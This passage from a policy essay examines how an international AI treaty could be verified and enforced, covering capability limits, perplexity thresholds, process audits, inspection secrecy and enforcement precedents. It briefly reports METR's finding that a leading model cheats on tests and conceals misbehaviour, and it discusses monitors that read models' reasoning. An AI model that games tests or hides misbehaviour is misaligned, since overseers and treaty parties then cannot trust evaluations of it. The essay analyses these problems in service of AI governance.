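A margin cannot make up for the lack of an agreed measure. To cover the 24-fold range in METR's results, a 24-hour limit would have to be lowered to about one hour. METR had already estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier and less capable model, so the treaty would ban models that companies had been selling for some time. Once governments had agreed on how to score cheating, a much smaller margin could cover the remaining uncertainty.

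They could also require the upper end of the confidence interval, instead of the central estimate, to fall below the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol would then fail a 24-hour limit even under METR's standard method, because its interval reached 40 hours. This rule would give a developer with a safe model a reason to help testers measure it precisely, but it would also keep some harmless models off the market until someone wrote better tests.

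Inspectors can use training compute to decide which models to test. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that so few organisations can pay for the largest training runs that fairly intense oversight, including capability audits, is practical. Its main concern is AI that automates AI research. In the strict version it describes, a trusted company needs permission for a training run above a compute threshold and promises not to meaningfully improve such automation. In a looser version, companies need no permission but may not produce a model that improves it. The looser version relies far more on testing, because the tests come after the model exists.

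Other drafts would let inspectors intervene earlier, before a model is finished. *Article IV*, a draft treaty article on training from If Anyone Builds It, would let an international agency ask for checkpoints during a run and order a pause if it found worrying abilities or behaviour. However, a checkpoint from the middle of the main training run has not had the later training that turns a text predictor into a capable agent. Testers would have to do some of that training themselves to see what the model might become, and they would probably do it less well than the developer.

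A compute trigger helps inspectors decide where to look, but as algorithms improve, a growing number of dangerous models will fall below any fixed trigger. A model can also change after it passes its tests, without another large training run. The trigger should therefore apply to a model's whole family, so that inspectors can ask for new tests when the developer adds training or tools.

### A common limit on perplexity

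In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure of capability, perplexity, which does not depend on any particular task (Pachocki, 2026). He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to "inform shared safety standards". He published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

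Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its log-perplexity is the average, over all *N* tokens, of how surprised it was by the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ]

If a model gave probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 to three correct tokens, its log-perplexity (lower is better) would be 0.71. Its perplexity would be *e* raised to that power, about 2, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

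Pachocki treats better prediction as the main source of surprising new abilities. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can store text in fewer bits when it predicts that text well. He describes modern AI development largely as harnessing the intelligence that comes from training better compressors. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what those abilities will be and says developers may not be testing for them yet.

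He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in monitoring AI, and would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Perplexity has advantages as a measure for a treaty. An inspector calculates it directly from the model's probabilities, so the parties have no test harness to argue about and the model can't cheat by finding the answer key. It can also give warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous METR employee quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is a better guide than compute alone, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

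Perplexity per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 100 words equally well, with a total surprise of 91. If one company splits the words into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their models score 0.70 and 0.54, and the second appears to be far past the limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. The companies would also have to use the same passage, one that none of their models had seen in training.

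A larger problem is that perplexity does not measure much of what makes a model capable. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki points out that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without reducing its perplexity. He also concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Near its minimum, tiny reductions in perplexity could mean large gains in intelligence, so a limit there would have to be extremely precise.

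A limit on perplexity could miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He attributes nearly all of that progress to step-by-step reasoning and training after the main run. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2. The figures have improved again since GPT-5.3, which makes perplexity more informative about current models. However, they are based on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact.

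The figures also describe the model before its later training, whereas customers use the finished product. Inspectors would need the developer's training records to show that the finished product came from the earlier model. A company that wanted to pass could also choose training data that made its model worse at the agreed passage and better at everything else.

Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he also did not name anyone to verify the milestone. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They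 asked other leading developers to promise never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

That shifts part of the question from what a model can do to how well people can monitor it. Monitoring may be easier to test, because inspectors could plant examples of known misbehaviour and count how many the monitor caught. But catching 95 out of 100 would show only how well the monitor detects the kinds of misbehaviour the inspectors thought of.

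### Auditing the process

In two articles for the legal website Just Security in November 2026, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly argue for limits on how companies work. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

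Their approach is attractive because an auditor can check what a company did, without having to prove that a model lacks an ability. The auditor can determine definitively whether the company ran the agreed tests before release and whether it kept the model disconnected from the internet until the results were in. Similarly, medicines regulators test samples of a drug but also inspect the factory, because a few good pills cannot prove that every batch is sound.

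Process rules could also combine the other designs. A treaty might require a developer to register a hash before testing, give rival institutes a fixed number of days with the model, record every prompt and harness used, and repeat the tests after a significant update. An auditor could check compliance with each duty through documents, computer logs and staff interviews. Skipping any of them would breach the treaty, even if nobody could determine how dangerous the model was.

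A company can still follow every step and build a dangerous model, because it can keep good records of a bad test and can easily show on paper that it tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. The rules would also have to specify what happens when a test finds a dangerous ability. Requiring training to stop at that point would bring back the argument over thresholds and scoring, but inspectors would be acting on something a model had done, which is the strongest evidence a test can provide.

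Martin and Kelly's case for restraint also depends on who does the auditing. A company that hires its own auditor may satisfy a regulator at home, which can question the auditor and punish a false report. The American and Chinese governments could do neither with an auditor hired by a firm in the other country. An audit would make mutual restraint rational only if each government had its own people on the audit team or enough of the underlying records to repeat the work.

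## Secrecy during inspection and enforcement after a violation

An American on an audit team in Beijing, checking whether a Chinese company had run the agreed tests, might also see how the company trains its models and which of its computers it uses for army work. A government that fully intends to keep an agreement can therefore still have good reason to refuse inspectors.

### Why honest governments refuse inspectors

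In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom negotiate limits on weapons, when weapons are expensive and a deal could usually achieve the same balance of power for less. They think the common explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could end its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. The watched state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. If the other state catches it, the deal ends. A deal has to meet two requirements:

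- **Transparency:** detection is likely enough that cheating does not pay.
- **Security:** inspection does not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by exploiting it, in a war or an arms race, than by keeping the deal.

Suppose a state would gain 30 points from cheating successfully and lose 10 if caught. It would expect no net gain from cheating once the chance of detection reached 75%. If inspections thorough enough to detect cheating even 60% of the time would show the other side how to win a war, no level of inspection would satisfy both governments. If a better method allowed detection rates of up to 80% without revealing that information, any rate between 75% and 80% would work.

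When satellites and spies alone can detect enough, states can make a deal without inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on missiles in 1972. Otherwise, they make a deal only if they can admit inspectors safely. The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, almost all of the time at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the security service that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign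 that he had weapons to hide.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its forces because inspectors would have discovered how weak those forces were. A minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain did accept limits on battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to watch.

The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles (INF) shows how negotiators can design inspections that reveal fewer secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round of talks, it suggested access to a single missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that would show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles.

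These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, which makes the fit weaker evidence. The arms races involved account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but fear of inspection may not have caused all of it. The model also assumes that both governments would want a deal if it were safe. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that this willingness has to come first, and in late 2026 the American government did not have it. But in a 2026 book summarised by New Books Network, Vaynman argues that new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies.

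### Secrets inside a data centre

According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections are most dangerous when the item inspected is small, quick to make and hard to tell from civilian goods, or when it shares a building with other secrets. Much of this applies to the contents of a large data centre, although the centre itself is easy to find.

An AI model is easier for an inspector to steal than a warhead because it can fit on a portable drive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that the model evaluators need is also the developer's most valuable property.

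Algorithms are even easier for inspectors to take away. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would confirm that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. To recognise a new method, an inspector has to study it, and may then remember it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

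Military data centres are even harder to inspect. A rival could use records of power use to tell when an intelligence agency was busy, and a complete list of sites to choose targets. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to build AI data centres away from military installations. That would make it safer to inspect commercial sites, but armies will want their own AI chips. Exempting those chips would make secret training possible, and both the United States and China would probably demand an exemption.

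American officials would suspect Chinese inspectors from the start. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that China was a "fast-following adversary" in AI. Companies would also object to inspections. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest computing clusters.

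### Letting inspectors see less

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections", which can begin within 12 hours of notification (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). Under a procedure called managed access, the host may protect its secrets by covering equipment, putting away papers, logging off computers and limiting inspectors to a sample of rooms they choose. It must then make every reasonable effort to address their concerns in another way. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

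Switching off the computers hides more in a data centre than in a chemical plant, because the inspectors are there to check the computers rather than chemicals. Managed access would let them count chips and trace cables with the screens off, but they would need another method to find out what the chips had computed.

An information barrier is a device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows only a simple result, as the INF sensor did. In the 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on equipment that would measure the radiation from a warhead component and show a green light if the component had agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. No treaty has used this equipment. The host worries that it secretly records the details, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged the light.

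The nearest AI equivalent is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software inside and signs it with a key derived from that secret. The developer and the tester each check that the hash matches the software they agreed on before sending in the weights and the test questions. The enclave then runs the agreed code, releases the result and shuts down.

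In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first such test with valuable secrets on both sides. Google supplied a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplied questions on weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British institute had used only GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of data.

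The Google test is progress, but the participants already trusted each other a good deal. Engineers could not replace all of Google's proprietary code, so the evaluators accepted that some of the software went uninspected. Google's own service verified the chip's signature. The test also ran on a single Nvidia chip, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April that such protection did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips.

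An enclave is safe only if the chipmaker and the cloud provider do not conspire against the user. In this test both were American, which would do little to reassure China. China also could not easily check the chips for tampering. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique gives enough protection against sabotage during design and manufacture.

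Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that keeps confidential data inside the monitored site. He calls it a working draft and invites specialists to correct it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that this kind of design should work between hostile states with the best hackers in the world, and should not make the site easier to break into. Cankaya and colleagues specified a network device but left the later steps, repeating the work and judging whether it was legal, to others.

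Limiting inspectors to yes-or-no answers does not fully protect a secret either. Twenty such answers can identify one possibility among a million, so inspectors who could keep asking whether a training run was larger than some figure would soon know its size. The parties would have to settle the questions in advance.

They would also have to choose checks that a machine can perform. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harm from AI in advance. A sealed computer might confirm that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, but it could not confirm that a model was safe until governments had agreed on a test.

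A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The developer publishes a hash of its weights and then proves that a model with that hash produced a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the amount of computation needed to produce these proofs as the main problem, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes it as prohibitive for commercial services. A proof also covers only the computation that the developer chose to prove, so inspectors would still have to look for other chips.

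Scher and Thiergart raise the more speculative possibility of using AI to review the secrets. An AI inspector could read everything, report a verdict and then be erased. Both governments would have to trust it, which would be difficult given that METR has found that a leading model cheats on tests and conceals misbehaviour.

Secrecy also makes it harder to act when an inspection indicates a violation. A red light from the inspection device may convince the governments that trust it, but they have no underlying evidence to show the others. A compliant state that gets a red light by mistake may have to reveal its secrets to prove that it complied.

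### When inspectors find a violation

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will respond when it catches a rival cheating, but the history of nuclear and chemical inspections gives less reason to be confident that it will.

In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples in North Korea that did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council, which only urged North Korea to comply. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994. After that deal collapsed, the board reported North Korea again in February 2003, and the Council took no action. The Council first imposed sanctions for a nuclear test in October 2006, days after the test and 13 years after the board's first report.

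In Iran, detection was weaker than enforcement. In 2002, exiled opponents of the government revealed a secret enrichment plant that inspectors had not found. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within ten months of receiving the case. The sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Wasil concludes from this that such agreements depend heavily on who governs the major powers.

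In Syria, a veto ended the detection of violations as well as the response to them. The Security Council set up an inquiry in 2015 to identify who was using chemical weapons there. The inquiry blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin that killed more than 80 people in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the inquiry's mandate that autumn, and the inquiry closed in November.

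Members of the chemical weapons agency, where no state has a veto, voted in 2018 to let the agency itself name those responsible for chemical attacks, and suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Stronger measures remained blocked in the UN Security Council. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an AI regime modelled partly on the agency's inspections and credits them with "clear consequences for noncompliance", which is hard to reconcile with Syria's case.

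The opposite failure is punishment without a violation, as when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Inspectors probably need such a rule, since otherwise a state could hide a violation by blocking inspections. But Saddam Hussein refused to cooperate largely because he feared for his own safety, so inspectors should ask more questions after a refusal before any punishment follows.

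Governments may also hesitate to respond to a violation because they want to keep the agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations to protect the arms control process. The INF treaty partly supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until five years later.

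### How much warning there would be

A response is useful only if it comes in time:

time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to work < time the violator needs for a decisive advantage

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to give other governments time to act if Iran broke it. Its limits on centrifuges and uranium lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

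The 10²⁶ FLOP training run in the earlier example took about 29 days. If the Security Council moved as fast as it did against Iran after the 2006 report, it would impose sanctions nine months after the training had finished. Nobody knows whether such a model would bring a decisive advantage, or how soon. An army might take years to make use of it. The danger is greatest if the model can automate AI research, because the violator could then use it to build a better one within months.

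Algorithmic progress shortens the time available to detect a hidden AI project. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a project that would take a year on a hidden cluster would take about four months if it started a year later, and 41 days if it started two years later.

Existing model weights further shorten the time available to stop a violation, because a violator can start from them instead of training a model from scratch. The violator can also copy the new model quickly. Two terabytes of weights take about 27 minutes to copy over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second, and after that an attack on the original data centre would not destroy the model. Inspectors who discover secret training in its last week may therefore have only the rest of that week to stop it.

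A government can also shut inspectors out before it starts violating an agreement. Russia stopped taking part in the transparency process of the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Shutting out inspectors under an AI agreement would alert other countries, but the chips would already be installed and running.

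Fast AI progress also worsens the secrecy problem. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the sooner a state could succeed by cheating, the more closely its rival has to watch it. An agreement that gives governments only weeks of warning before a cheater succeeds needs more intrusive inspections than one that gives them a year, and those inspections expose more secrets.

### Penalties that might come in time

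One way to save time is to agree on the punishment in advance. Under the Iran deal, a party could complain of serious violations, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. The procedure removed the need for a new Security Council decision, but it could not make Russia and China cooperate, and both called the move invalid. Because a party still had to decide to complain, the sanctions returned six years after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits.

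Penalties could take effect faster if chips enforced them. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes a concept called FlexHEG, in which chips would enforce rules that governments could update only through a secure multilateral channel. Such a chip might stop working if its owner's permit expired.

An agreement enforced by switching off chips must specify who can do so. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If the United States and China both had to approve, each could veto its own punishment. If either could act alone, it could shut down the other's banks and hospitals, and neither military would want to rely on those chips. False alarms are another danger. A system with a 1% false-alarm rate per monthly check has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in five years.

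Cutting off the supply of new chips is less drastic, and it is practical against most countries because the supply chain is concentrated. But the violator keeps the chips it already has, which may be enough to finish the prohibited work. The threat is also weaker against China, which already faces American export controls and is building its own chips. It is useless against the United States unless the country's suppliers refuse to sell to it.

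Smuggling reduces the effect further. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* discusses the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported AI chips to have security features, possibly including regular location checks. The paper also discusses whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions and whether other countries would still trust American technology.

The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose could probably stop a small country from violating the agreement if the United States and China agreed to act. If either of those two were the violator, the coalition would lose one of its two leaders, and attacking the data centres of a nuclear-armed state could start a war far worse than many violations.

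The most believable threat either government could make is to resume its own development if the other violates the agreement. This needs no vote, and each government could prepare by keeping its engineers and chips ready. However, it would restart the race the agreement was meant to stop, and it would come too late if the violator already had a decisive lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

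Governments could instead make cheating slower. If they scrapped existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, according to Scher and colleagues, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI. Dividing chips into small groups joined by slow cables, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would sacrifice much less. A government that wanted to train a large model would first have to rewire the data centre in front of the inspectors or expel them, and either would give its rivals some warning before training began.
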